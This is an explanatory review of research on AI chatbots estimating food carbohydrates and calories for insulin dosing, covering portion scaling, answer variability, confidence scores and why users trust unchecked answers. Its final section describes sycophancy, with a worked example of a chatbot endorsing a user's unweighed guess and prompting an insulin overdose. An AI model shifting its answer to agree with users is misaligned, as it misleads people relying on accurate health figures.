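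Estimates from three of the seven models scaled almost proportionally with the amount of food: Qwen3.5-35B (0.979), gpt-oss-20b (0.978) and Gemma-4-26B (0.954). The other four ranged from 0.709 for Mistral-Small-3.2 down to 0.548 for Llama-3.1-8B. These four overestimated by 47% to 130% at a quarter of the default amount and underestimated by 20% to 34% at four times the default. At the default amount they were only 2% to 10% too high on average, so a test with one ordinary portion of each food would have missed the problem.

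The four models had the numbers they needed. They nearly always repeated the stated weight correctly, and when asked for the calories in 100 g of each food, they were typically off by 11% to 21%. To find out what went wrong, Riccio and colleagues looked at the probability that each model assigned to every possible answer. They used two reference values, the model's default estimate when no amount is stated and the result of multiplying its own calories per 100 g by the stated weight. The probability usually gathered around a single value between the two, so the answer was a compromise between the default estimate and the correct calculation. A model that sometimes gave one and sometimes the other would have favoured both values.

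Multiplying outside the model removes the compromise. The researchers asked for energy per 100 g in a separate question that didn't mention weight, then used ordinary code to multiply the answer by the weight. At the smallest and largest portions, this reduced the four models' typical error from a factor of between 1.47 and 2.43 to one of between 1.20 and 1.38. The remaining error comes from the energy density estimates. The method didn't help Qwen3.5-35B because its direct answers were already close to proportional and its density estimates were about 9% too low.

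Giving the models the correct density also worked for three of the four. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, often misused the density, and in 28% of cases it gave the figure for 100 g as the answer for the whole portion. Asking for step-by-step working also brought the other three close to proportional scaling.

Three of the seven models did well when the researchers used a detailed prompt for a food-logging app. When the researchers simply asked how many kilocalories were in a given weight of a food, six of the seven compressed their estimates severely, with elasticities as low as 0.294. Only gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before it answers, kept an elasticity near 1. People usually ask plain questions, so the second result may be closer to everyday use. But the researchers did not test ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and the good result for a reasoning model gives some grounds for optimism about them.

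They also did not measure carbohydrate, though the same arithmetic applies. If cooked pasta contains 30 g of carbohydrate per 100 g, a model that is correct at 200 g and has an elasticity of 0.7 would estimate 37 g of carbohydrate for a 100 g portion that contains 30 g, and about 97 g for a 400 g portion that contains 120 g. The model would overestimate small portions, which are what small children eat. For the average virtual child described earlier, insulin dosed for the extra 7 g would lower glucose by about 30 mg/dL.

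Anyone with a kitchen scale can use the two-step method. They can ask the chatbot how much carbohydrate 100 g of the food contains, or better, read it from the packet, then use a calculator to scale that figure to the weight of their portion. The method doesn't help in a restaurant, where the weight is unknown.

### Estimates from typed descriptions

Chatbots give much better estimates when the user types in the foods and their weights than when the user uploads a photo. *NutriMLLM* (2026) compared text and photo input across 65 nutrients. GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had average errors of 49% to 75% when given the name of a food, and 118% to 138% on one set of photographs. These percentages are far higher than for carbohydrate alone, because most of the nutrients are vitamins, minerals and individual fats, and the measure penalises missing answers. The text and photo tests also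 used different sets of items, but the direction of the difference is still clear.

The most favourable results for carbohydrate come from Zagaroli and colleagues, who gave four chatbots typed descriptions of 124 meals in late 2025. Three clinicians worked out the reference values together from American and Italian food tables. In the table below, "large meals" are the 24 or so with more than 50 g of carbohydrate.

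| Chatbot | Bias | 95% limits | Meals within 10 g | Large meals off by more than 10 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.0 | −0.3 g | −7.8 to +7.2 g | 98.4% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.8 g | −21.9 to +18.2 g | 91.1% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | −1.1 g | −22.1 to +19.9 g | 89.5% | 29.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | −2.6 g | −25.2 to +20.1 g | 88.7% | 45.8% |

Only two of ChatGPT's 124 estimates missed by more than 10 g of carbohydrate and none missed by more than 15 g, so most people who dose insulin by meal could have used its answers safely. Later versions may be better. The conditions were ideal, though, with entries such as 80 g of whole wheat pasta with 10 g of olive oil, and the researchers expect ordinary descriptions to give worse results. The typical meal was also small, with about 30 g of carbohydrate. In the large meals, Gemini and DeepSeek erred mainly by underestimating, as they would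 if their estimates drifted toward a typical serving.

#### How margins and reference values shape the verdict

Zagaroli and colleagues tested whether each chatbot's estimates were equivalent to the clinicians' within 5%. ChatGPT's were, while Gemini's and DeepSeek's were equivalent only within 10%. These margins apply to the average over all meals, where 10% is about 3.4 g, and not to individual meals. DeepSeek met the 10% margin even though its estimates for individual meals were off by up to about 20 g in either direction.

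A finding of "no significant difference" is an even weaker assurance of accuracy. The scoping review *Evaluation of large language model–generated information in diabetes health patient education* cites a study in which estimates from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini showed no significant difference from the actual carbohydrate content. Such a test generally checks whether estimates are consistently too high or too low, and scattered errors make that bias harder to detect. A chatbot with widely scattered errors can therefore pass more easily than one with a small, consistent bias. Claude passed in the test above, although nearly half of its estimates for large meals were off by more than 10 g. The same review cites two other studies in which accuracy differed between models.

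Reference values are uncertain too. Zagaroli and colleagues noted 30 faults in ChatGPT's answers and attributed a third of them to discrepancies in the reference, such as the choice of food table. *Nutrition Data Infrastructure for the AI Era* (Liao and Li, 2026) cites a review in which the calculated nutrient intake from an identical diet varied by 20% to 45% depending on the database. Carbohydrate values for plain foods probably vary less, but a 5% margin may still be smaller than the difference between two reputable food tables.

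*NutriBench* (Hua, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024), the largest test of typed meals, used 11,857 meal descriptions from dietary surveys in 11 countries. It counted an estimate as correct if it was within 7.5 g of the true carbohydrate content, which is half a unit of insulin for someone with a ratio of 15 g per unit. But for the person with a ratio of 10 g per unit, the same error is three quarters of a unit, which lowers glucose by about 38 mg/dL, more than their 30 mg/dL margin. The best model at the time, GPT-4o, was correct for 66.8% of the meals it answered, with a mean absolute error of 8.6 g.

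In August 2026, Liao and Li raised this to 84.6%, with a mean absolute error of 4.3 g, using their own service. It uses Gemini 3.6 Flash to match each food to a record in a nutrient database and declines to answer when no record fits, which happened for 3.6% of meals. Not all of this large improvement reflects better estimation. About 93% of the benchmark's meals come from the United States, and their correct values come from a government food database that the service also searches, so it was partly looking up the answers. The comparison is also between a newer model with a database and an older model without one, so it is unclear how much the model and the database each contributed.

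Looking up carbohydrate values does address a weakness in chatbot estimates. Hua and colleagues examined 100 meals for which GPT-4o's carbohydrate estimate was off by more than 50 g. In every case, it had listed the foods and done the arithmetic correctly but used the wrong carbohydrate value for one or more foods. With photographs, the error is more often in the estimated weight of the food, which no nutrient database contains. That may be why Coburn, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Open-KNEAD*, found cases where looking foods up no longer improves estimates from meal images.

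### How accurate people are

People with type 1 diabetes also miscount, even with training and experience. *A Comparative Study on Carbohydrate Estimation* cites a study of 50 adults who underestimated 63% of their meals, with an average error of 20% of the carbohydrate in a meal. In another study it cites, 82% of 61 patients overestimated, by 40%. These errors differ in both direction and size, so there is no single human error rate to compare with a chatbot's. Neither figure covers parents, who count carbohydrates for small children.

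People's estimates also drift toward a typical serving. According to *Nutrition education to type 1 diabetes patients*, patients in one study overestimated most small meals and underestimated most big ones. The paper suggests they may have a standard dose in mind and adjust it by only a unit or two. This makes comparing the chatbot's figure with one's own guess a weaker safeguard. If the user and the chatbot both lean toward a typical serving, their estimates for an unusually small or large plate of pasta will tend to agree even when both are wrong.

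Professionals are not reliably better than chatbots when they work from memory. Hua and colleagues asked three nutritionists to estimate the carbohydrates in 72 of their American meals without looking anything up. On average, 42% of the nutritionists' estimates were within 7.5 g, compared with 61% of GPT-4o's. The researchers then simulated insulin dosing based on each set of estimates in 20 virtual patients. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL 4.2% of the time with GPT-4o's estimates and 6.8% to 8.8% of the time with the nutritionists'.

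The nutritionists pointed out that the ban on looking things up made the comparison artificial. One of them repeated the task with her usual resources and scored 60%, almost the same as GPT-4o. She did better than GPT-4o when the description gave weights in grams (74% to 63%) and worse when it used measures such as cups (44% to 58%). These results come from one person and fewer than 40 meals of each kind, so each gap amounts to only about four meals. The gaps are at least plausible, because a food table gives an exact answer for 80 g of pasta but not for a hearty bowl. When the weights are known, a chatbot's main advantage is speed. The nutritionists took an average of 43 minutes without looking anything up, while a smaller OpenAI model took two minutes.

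For calories, the human alternative looks weaker. The Perth trial also tested four established ways of recording what people ate the day before. Li uses its published averages to derive rough 95% ranges of −52% to +62% and −55% to +59% for two questionnaires that participants filled in themselves. When trained staff analysed participants' photographs, the range was −28% to +31%, close to Gemini 3.8 Flash's limits. Li declines to rank the methods because the results come from different days and possibly different people. Even so, someone keeping a rough food diary would probably lose little by using a good model, as long as they treat a single day's total as approximate.

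A fair comparison for insulin dosing would give people and chatbots the same weighed meals and the same information about them. People could also use labels, food tables and their memory of past meals, since the chatbot would replace estimates made that way. The meals would include toddler-sized and very large portions, and the chatbot would receive the kinds of photos and hurried descriptions that users actually send. The study would report the error in grams for each meal and, separately, how often each method overestimates by more than 10 g. It would also need a third group of people who see the chatbot's estimate and can change it, because their final figure determines the dose. None of these studies meets all of those conditions. Li used weighed meals but did not have people estimate them. Hua and colleagues included people's estimates, but for only 72 meals, all described in text.

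## Whether the same question gets the same answer, and what stated confidence is worth

Researchers testing accuracy usually send each meal to a chatbot once. A person who sends the same photo of pasta twice may get 60 g of carbohydrate the first time and 75 g the second, and at least one of those answers must be wrong. Repeatability is how closely the answers agree when someone asks the same model the same question again. Accuracy is how close the answers are to the truth. A kitchen scale that always reads 20 g too low is repeatable but inaccurate. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with a stated confidence of 80%, about 80 of them will be correct.

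### Why a model's answer can change

A language model writes its reply in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 ÷ temperature, rescales the results so they add up to 1, and uses these new probabilities to draw a token. At a temperature of 0.01, the power is 100, which greatly widens the gaps between the probabilities. Suppose a model gives "200 g" of rice a probability of 60% and "300 g" a probability of 40%, treating each figure as one token. At 0.01 it will practically never answer 300 g. If the split is 51% to 49%, it will still answer 300 g about once in 56 replies.

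At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same request should always produce the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. Servers also process many people's requests together in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) stresses that rounding alone is not enough to make replies vary, because the same batch can give the same result every time. But the user's photo lands in a different batch each time. Even a request that runs alone can vary, according to *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), because servers save and reuse parts of earlier calculations.

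*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that a change in the last digit matters only if two tokens are almost tied. But the rest of the reply builds on whichever token the model picks, so a model that has written "300 g of rice" will then calculate the carbohydrate in 300 g. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical effects barely move probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly change those between 0.2 and 0.8. This may partly explain why estimates vary far more for some photos than for others, since a deep dish of rice has many likely weights and two slices of bread have only one.

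Engineers can remove the batch effect by having the computer always add numbers in the same order. The same photo would then be more likely to get the same estimate each time, but that estimate would not necessarily be more accurate than the others the model might have given.

### One photo, five hundred answers

In an April 2026 preprint, Tim Street, who writes the blog Diabettech, measured how consistently AI models estimate carbohydrates from food photos. He took 13 photos of real meals on a phone and sent each one about 500 times to each of four models, for a total of 26,904 queries. He adapted his prompt from iAPS, an open-source app that people use to automate insulin delivery. The temperature setting was 0.01, according to the preprint's summary as quoted by YeGoblynQueenne in a forum discussion.

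Every model gave varying estimates for the same photo. The table shows the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the answers divided by their average) and the range (the gap between the lowest and highest answers). Street gives the ranges in units of insulin, at 10 g per unit, and they are converted to grams here.

| Model | Median coefficient of variation | Median range | Widest range for any photo |
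|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 9 g | 136 g |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 23 g | 166 g |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 29 g | 162 g |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 47 g | 429 g |

The ranges exaggerate the variation that someone who asks only once or twice would see. If 500 answers follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest are about six standard deviations apart, but two answers picked at random differ by only a little more than one on average. For a 60 g meal and a coefficient of variation of 11%, the range is about 40 g, but two answers typically differ by 7 g. Even 7 g can matter, since the person in the earlier example could overestimate a meal by only 6 g before their glucose fell below 70 mg/dL.

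The widest range came from a photo of paella, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates ran from 55 g to 484 g. The gap is equivalent to 42.9 units of insulin, which Street calls a potential fatality. A death is possible but unlikely, because a plate with 484 g of carbohydrate would need more than 1.5 kg of cooked rice, and most people would notice that the estimate was absurd. Street also notes in Diabettech's *Bolt AI into your loop* (August 2026) that the maximum dose set on an automated system limits the damage from a wrong carbohydrate entry. A smaller outlier is probably more dangerous because it looks normal. If the plate held 70 g and the model estimated 110 g, the person in our example would take 4 units too many, enough to lower their glucose by about 200 mg/dL if it started high enough.

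Street also checked accuracy, using the five photos for which he had a packet label or a weighed portion. At 1 unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate, all of Claude's estimates would have produced a dose within 2 units of the correct one. GPT-5.4 missed by more than 2 units in 37% of queries and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 12%. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed by more than 5 units in 12%, and its worst answer would have added 11.3 units to the dose for a meal containing 34 g of carbohydrate. Street classes errors under 1 unit as safe and those from 1 to 2 units as moderate. These categories are lenient for someone with a small margin, because an overdose of 1 unit would lower blood glucose from 100 to 50 mg/dL in the person in our example.

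### A consistent answer can be consistently wrong

The cheese sandwich from the earlier dosing example, which contained 40 g of carbohydrate, shows most clearly that a repeatable answer can still be wrong. Almost all of the carbohydrate was in two thick slices of white bread, and the packet listed the amount per slice. Claude and both Gemini models gave estimates near 28 g, while GPT-5.4 averaged 74 g. Claude was the most consistent, with a coefficient of variation of 0.3% over 510 queries (a standard deviation of less than 0.1 g), but its answer was 12 g too low.

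Averaging several answers would not have helped. The expected squared error of an average of n independent answers is:

bias² + variance ÷ n

Asking again and averaging the answers reduces the variance but not the bias, which here means the average error over repeated answers about a single meal rather than over many meals. In Claude's estimates for the sandwich, the bias contributes 12² = 144 to the mean squared error and the variance less than 0.01, so the average of 500 answers is just as wrong as one.

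A second opinion from another chatbot could make things worse, because someone who asked Claude and then either Gemini model would see two figures near 28 g and might reasonably feel reassured. The models may be using the same figure of about 14 g per slice of bread, which is roughly right for a standard thin slice. This would fit the drift toward typical servings seen in other tests, though Street did not test the explanation.

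Street found the same problem with Carbetic, a dedicated carbohydrate-counting app that takes three photos from different angles. In Diabettech's *Why is the cheese sandwich the downfall of AI carb counting*, he reports that five estimates for a cheese sandwich varied by 6 g, and his percentages imply a range of about 16 to 22 g. The estimates were also too low. This was an informal test of one app, but it suggests that extra photos do not necessarily fix the estimate for bread.

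The models also consistently misnamed some foods. Claude called a Bakewell tart a "Linzer torte" in all 510 queries. Three of the four models always called crema catalana crème brûlée, which probably matters little because the two desserts are so similar. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly listed deli meat in the cheese sandwich in 17.4% of queries. Street suggests that this could inflate the carbohydrate estimate, although deli meat usually contains very little carbohydrate. Users can see such mistakes if the app lists the foods, but a wrong weight for the bread is much harder to spot.

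### What stated confidence is worth

A user who sees one estimate can't tell whether it is an outlier. If a chatbot estimates that a bowl of pasta contains 75 g of carbohydrate, it might give 75 g every time, or it might usually give 55 g. Users who know roughly what to expect will catch an estimate of 484 g for paella, but not a plausible mistake. A confidence score would help if models gave lower scores to their worse estimates.

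Street asked the models for a confidence score between 0 and 1 for every food item. The scores averaged 0.78 for GPT-5.4, 0.80 for Claude and 0.91 for both Gemini models. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was −0.01 for Claude, −0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, −0.14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.17 for GPT-5.4. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Even at −0.17, confidence accounts for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy (0.17² ≈ 0.03). Street reasonably concludes that an app could not use these scores to filter out bad estimates.

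This is not strictly a test of calibration. A model that always states a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for choosing which answers to trust. Calibration also depends on what counts as right. Claude's confidence was about 0.80 for both the cheese sandwich and a bakery cookie, though its average error on the cookie was only 1.9 g. All of its sandwich estimates were wrong if "right" means within 10 g, but right if it means within 15 g. A confidence score for a number therefore means little without a stated margin, such as "80% sure that this is within 10 g".

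The scores may also partly reflect confidence about what the food is, since the prompt asked for only one score per food. A model could be confident that it was looking at bread but unsure of the grams of carbohydrate. Claude gave its lowest average score, 0.65, to the churros, which it misidentified more than any other food, and this may be weak evidence of such an effect. But it gave 0.92 to the crema catalana, which it misnamed every time. A user who sees "92%" beside a carbohydrate figure will probably assume that it applies to the figure.

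Claude's average error was larger when its stated confidence was above 0.85 (17.3 g) than when it was lower (9.1 g). Street calls the score "actively misleading" on this basis, but "uninformative" is a safer description, because he had reference values for only nine meals, and one or two badly estimated meals with high scores could produce the whole difference.

### How well the study stands up

Readers of the blog objected that Street had not asked people to estimate the same meals. He replied that human estimates are already well known to be inaccurate and that people's answers are less spread out. The second point is plausible for someone who looks at the same plate twice, but he gave no figures for it. The lack of a human group does not affect the measured variation between a model's answers, but it weakens his advice that no model is safe for unsupervised insulin dosing, because a person's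 own estimate may be equally poor. Street took up the comparison in a follow-up, Diabettech's *Almost AGI?*, whose headline verdict is that the latest models have not yet been shown to beat humans.

Another complaint was that the models received a photo without the context a person would have. One reader wrote that adding brand names and other details produced narrow and accurate estimates. More information probably does help. *Evaluating Large Multimodal Models for Nutrition Analysis* (2025) tested eight models with the location, the time and information about the food added to the photo, and for one illustrated meal this reduced the calorie error by 23 percentage points. In Diabettech's earlier cookie test, estimates also converged once the chatbots had the weight. Street answers, fairly, that many people send only a photo, but his results may overstate the variation for someone who also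 types in the weight or copies the label.

The small number of meals is a more serious weakness. Sending a photo 500 times shows precisely how a model responds to that photo, but not how it responds to other meals. Each of the five photos with strong reference values supplied about a fifth of the accuracy results. GPT-5.4 made large insulin errors in 37% of those results, and the cheese sandwich alone could account for more than half of them. A single photo could account for all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12%. For four of the other eight meals, Street estimated the portion himself, so any error there may be partly his. He set no reference value for the remaining four, including the paella. The study is good evidence that answers vary, but it does little to establish which models are more accurate.

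Street is also an advocate who presents his data as the evidence base for the British diabetes technology network's warning against using general-purpose models as insulin calculators. He headlined the most extreme results. He said in April that he was submitting the paper to the journal *Diabetologia*, and his follow-up still calls it a preprint. He offers the full dataset only on request, which makes the results harder to check. His counts aren't necessarily wrong, but these are good reasons to look for independent tests.

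#### An independent test

*Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management* (Wang, Lane and Waki, 2026) confirmed the basic finding in a peer-reviewed journal. The researchers used 20 pairs of photos, each pair showing the same meal from two camera angles or with the dishes rearranged, and sent every photo 60 times to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The estimates varied even with settings meant to remove randomness. The researchers did not compare the estimates with the true values, so the study measures repeatability, not accuracy. Two of the three hold equity in a start-up that hopes to sell this technology, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

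Their design separates the variation between answers to one photo from the effect of taking a different photo. For photos A and B of the same meal:

average squared difference = (average for A − average for B)² + variance for A + variance for B

Suppose the answers average 50 g for one photo of the pasta and 62 g for another, with a standard deviation of 4 g for each. The typical difference between an answer for the first photo and an answer for the second is then √(144 + 16 + 16), or about 13 g. If the model gave the same answer every time it saw the same photo, the difference would still be 12 g. Making the server's arithmetic repeatable would therefore do little for a person who moves the phone slightly before taking another picture.

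GPT-5.1 was more variable overall than the older GPT-4o, mainly because it reacted more to changes in the photo. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may be more sensitive to small visual details. A newer model will not necessarily be more repeatable, which is relevant to the objection that Street's models are out of date. In Street's own test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's median variation was almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although 3.1 Pro's worst range was much narrower.

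Advice based on glucose and insulin data also varies. For the August article, Street used an app's workflow to send his own data to eleven models, 490 times in total, and asked for advice on his pump settings. Four of the models recommended no changes. Another proposed 14 different correction factors, from 30 to 180, when his current setting was 56. For glucose 112 mg/dL above target, those settings would give corrections of 0.6 to 3.7 units, compared with his usual 2. Because the responses quoted his data accurately, Diabettech thinks they varied because the data support more than one reasonable interpretation.

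### Why a stable average can hide unstable answers

Li's October 2026 test of calorie estimates only appears to contradict Street. Li ran eight newer models three times each on before-and-after photos of 100 meals. Each model's average error across the meals varied by at most 1.4 percentage points between runs. GPT-6.1 sol, for example, had average errors of 20.5%, 20.7% and 21.2%.

Individual answers varied much more. Two answers about the same meal differed by 6% to 12% of its true energy on average, depending on the model, and the median coefficient of variation was 3.5% to 8.2%. The average error can stay the same even when individual estimates change. Suppose two meals each contain 600 kcal, and a model estimates 660 and 600 kcal in the first run, then 600 and 660 kcal in the second. The average error is 30 kcal both times, although each estimate has changed by 60 kcal. Over 100 meals,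 most such changes cancel out. The 1.4-point figure is therefore more reassuring for a researcher comparing models than for a person about to inject insulin for one meal.

The variation on single meals is similar in the two studies, with medians of 2.4% to 11.0% for Street's models and 3.5% to 8.2% for Li's, but the figures are not directly comparable. Li measured energy, which Wang and colleagues found to be the most repeatable of the six quantities they tested, so carbohydrate estimates might vary more. But Li also left the temperature at each company's default, which usually allows more randomness than Street's setting.

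Li's results also suggest that, for most meals, variation between repeated answers accounts for little of the error. If a model is typically wrong by 20% and random variation contributes 5%, eliminating that variation would only reduce the error to √(20² − 5²), or about 19.4%, because most of the error is the same each time the user asks.

Three answers per meal are too few to find rare outliers. An answer that comes up once in a hundred tries has a 3% chance of appearing in three queries, but a 99% chance of appearing in 500. Even if a few occurred among Li's 300 queries per model, the median would not show them. Street's design is much better at detecting rare outliers, while Li's covers far more meals and gives a better idea of ordinary variation.

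## Why people accept answers they cannot check

A wrong answer from a chatbot causes harm only when someone acts on it. Being able to verify an answer is different from trusting it or relying on it. Verifying requires something independent to check the answer against, such as a food label, a glucose meter or medical training. Someone who doubts that a bowl of pasta contains 60 g of carbohydrate can weigh the pasta and check the label, but someone who asks whether numb toes are a sign of nerve damage usually has no similar way to check the answer.

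People often act on answers without checking them, even when they could. For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 30 followed the advice and only 12 cross-checked it, so at least 18 followed it unchecked. Participants trusted chatbots about as much as other sources, but they were less likely to follow or check a chatbot's advice than advice from a search engine or health website.

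People can prefer a chatbot's advice without following it. In the experiment *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody. They preferred the chatbot's advice to a person's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. People may defer more on medical questions, where they know they lack expertise.

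### How convincing a wrong answer looks

Laypeople and doctors judge the same answers very differently. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete questions like those people ask when diagnosing themselves. Of the 94 answers, 31% were accepted as correct by both experts and non-experts, and the two groups agreed on only 34%. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found clear differences in quality, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete were also harder for laypeople to understand. With only ten laypeople, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in their ratings, although five physicians were enough to find one.

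*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a larger scale with GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health forum, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI's answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. The researchers then ran three experiments with about 100 people each, using 30 answers of each type. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and roughly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

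In the second experiment, 96 people who did not know the source rated answers as if they were the patient. All ratings except validity are out of 5.

| Rating | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
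| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants were about as willing to follow the inaccurate AI answers as the doctors' answers (the difference between 3.85 and 3.68 was not statistically significant). In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly labelled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label made people trust the accurate AI answers more, but not the inaccurate ones, so participants may have noticed some difference in quality.

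The word "inaccurate" overstates how bad some of these answers were. An answer counted as inaccurate if one physician called it accurate and the other three answered "maybe". The physicians also seem to have known that an AI had written the answers. When six others rated the AI's and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. The doctors' replies were also a weak standard for comparison because they were hurried forum posts that participants found harder to understand. The experiment shows that laypeople accept doubtful answers that are well written, which is a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests.

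### Where information gets lost

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, tested people's whole conversations with chatbots, which ratings of finished answers leave out. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to name the relevant conditions and choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the NHS's.

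When the models received the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, which works out to a little under half of cases.

Some participants did not give the model all the relevant information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. Across all the conversations, each model named a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time.

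More correct suggestions were lost when participants turned the models' replies into final answers. Fewer than 34.5% of final answers contained a relevant condition, so participants dropped about half or more of the correct suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have done nearly as well, so participants had little ability to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

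This result reflects both overreliance and other errors. Some participants relied too much on the model and accepted a wrong suggestion, but others ignored a correct one or didn't give the model enough information. Those who ignored a correct suggestion needed to rely on the model more, and a general warning to distrust chatbots could have made their answers worse.

Small differences in how people described their symptoms also mattered. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of bleeding around the brain. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. This was a reason to answer differently, though Bean and colleagues present the answers as inconsistent. GPT-4o failed by not asking the first person how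 the headache had started.

The participants were not ill, and naming a condition matters less than choosing the right care. People using the models chose the right care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. In a web summary, Bean and colleagues conclude that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". The study supports this conclusion for naming conditions but not for choosing care.

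#### Whether newer models change the result

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. A stronger model would probably know more and explain it better, but the user would still decide what to tell it. For that reason, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), a comment from the American Academy of Family Physicians, argues that chatbots must learn to ask for details that patients don't know are relevant.

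In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Google offered 5,960 American adults either a plain chatbot or one of two versions that guided them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and more of the people who had them felt prepared. But these users were about to see a doctor, so the study doesn't show whether guided conversations lead to better decisions at home.

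Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the supervising physicians did not have to stop any conversations for safety reasons, although they corrected or supplemented up to six. The study had no comparison group, and the physicians would have caught errors that a person at home might miss.

Huazhong University of Science and Technology ran the trial that most closely matches the Oxford design, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. The university enrolled 6,360 people and finished the trial in July 2025. According to its listing on Veeva, the trial compares people using DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, with people using a search engine. The results do not appear to be public yet.

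Another randomised trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, compared ChatGPT with Ada, a dedicated symptom app. Participants judged how urgently a case needed care before and after using one of the tools. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT. ChatGPT users became worse at recognising cases that people could safely manage themselves, with accuracy falling from 16.3% to 8.1%. Even Ada users tended to keep their own opinions. They switched to the correct answer only 37% of the time when they were wrong and Ada was right, and kept the correct answer 72% of the time when they were right and Ada was wrong.

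### When the answer agrees with the user

People usually come to a chatbot with an opinion. Confirmation bias is the tendency to give more weight to information that fits what one already believes. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) tested for this bias with a simulated voice assistant, using 81 participants and 648 trials in total. In each trial, a participant read a list of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A recorded voice then agreed or disagreed, and the participant chose again.

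Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the voice disagreed and in 1.2% when it agreed. Their average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42 after agreement, but after disagreement it barely fell, from 4.42 to 4.34. A warm, human-like voice had no more influence than a flat, mechanical one, although participants rated it as more trustworthy.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues attribute the lopsided change in confidence to confirmation bias, but it is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the average after disagreement combines two groups. People who kept their diagnosis lost 0.36 points of confidence, while those who switched were rating a different diagnosis from before. The people most unsettled by the recording had probably switched, so the 0.36-point drop leaves them out. The experiment also had no correct answers, so it cannot show how often people followed bad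 advice. It does show that agreement made people more confident, even though the recording was designed to agree or disagree regardless of the evidence.

Chatbots tend to shift towards what the user believes at the expense of accuracy, a tendency called sycophancy. Suppose a chatbot estimates that a serving of pasta contains 60 g of carbohydrate, and the user replies that it looks more like 90 g. The chatbot should revise its estimate if the user has weighed the pasta. But if the user is only guessing and the chatbot agrees anyway, the person in the earlier dosing example would take 3 extra units of insulin, enough to lower their glucose by about 150 mg/dL. They would also feel surer of the dose because the chatbot seems to confirm their estimate, when it is only repeating their guess.

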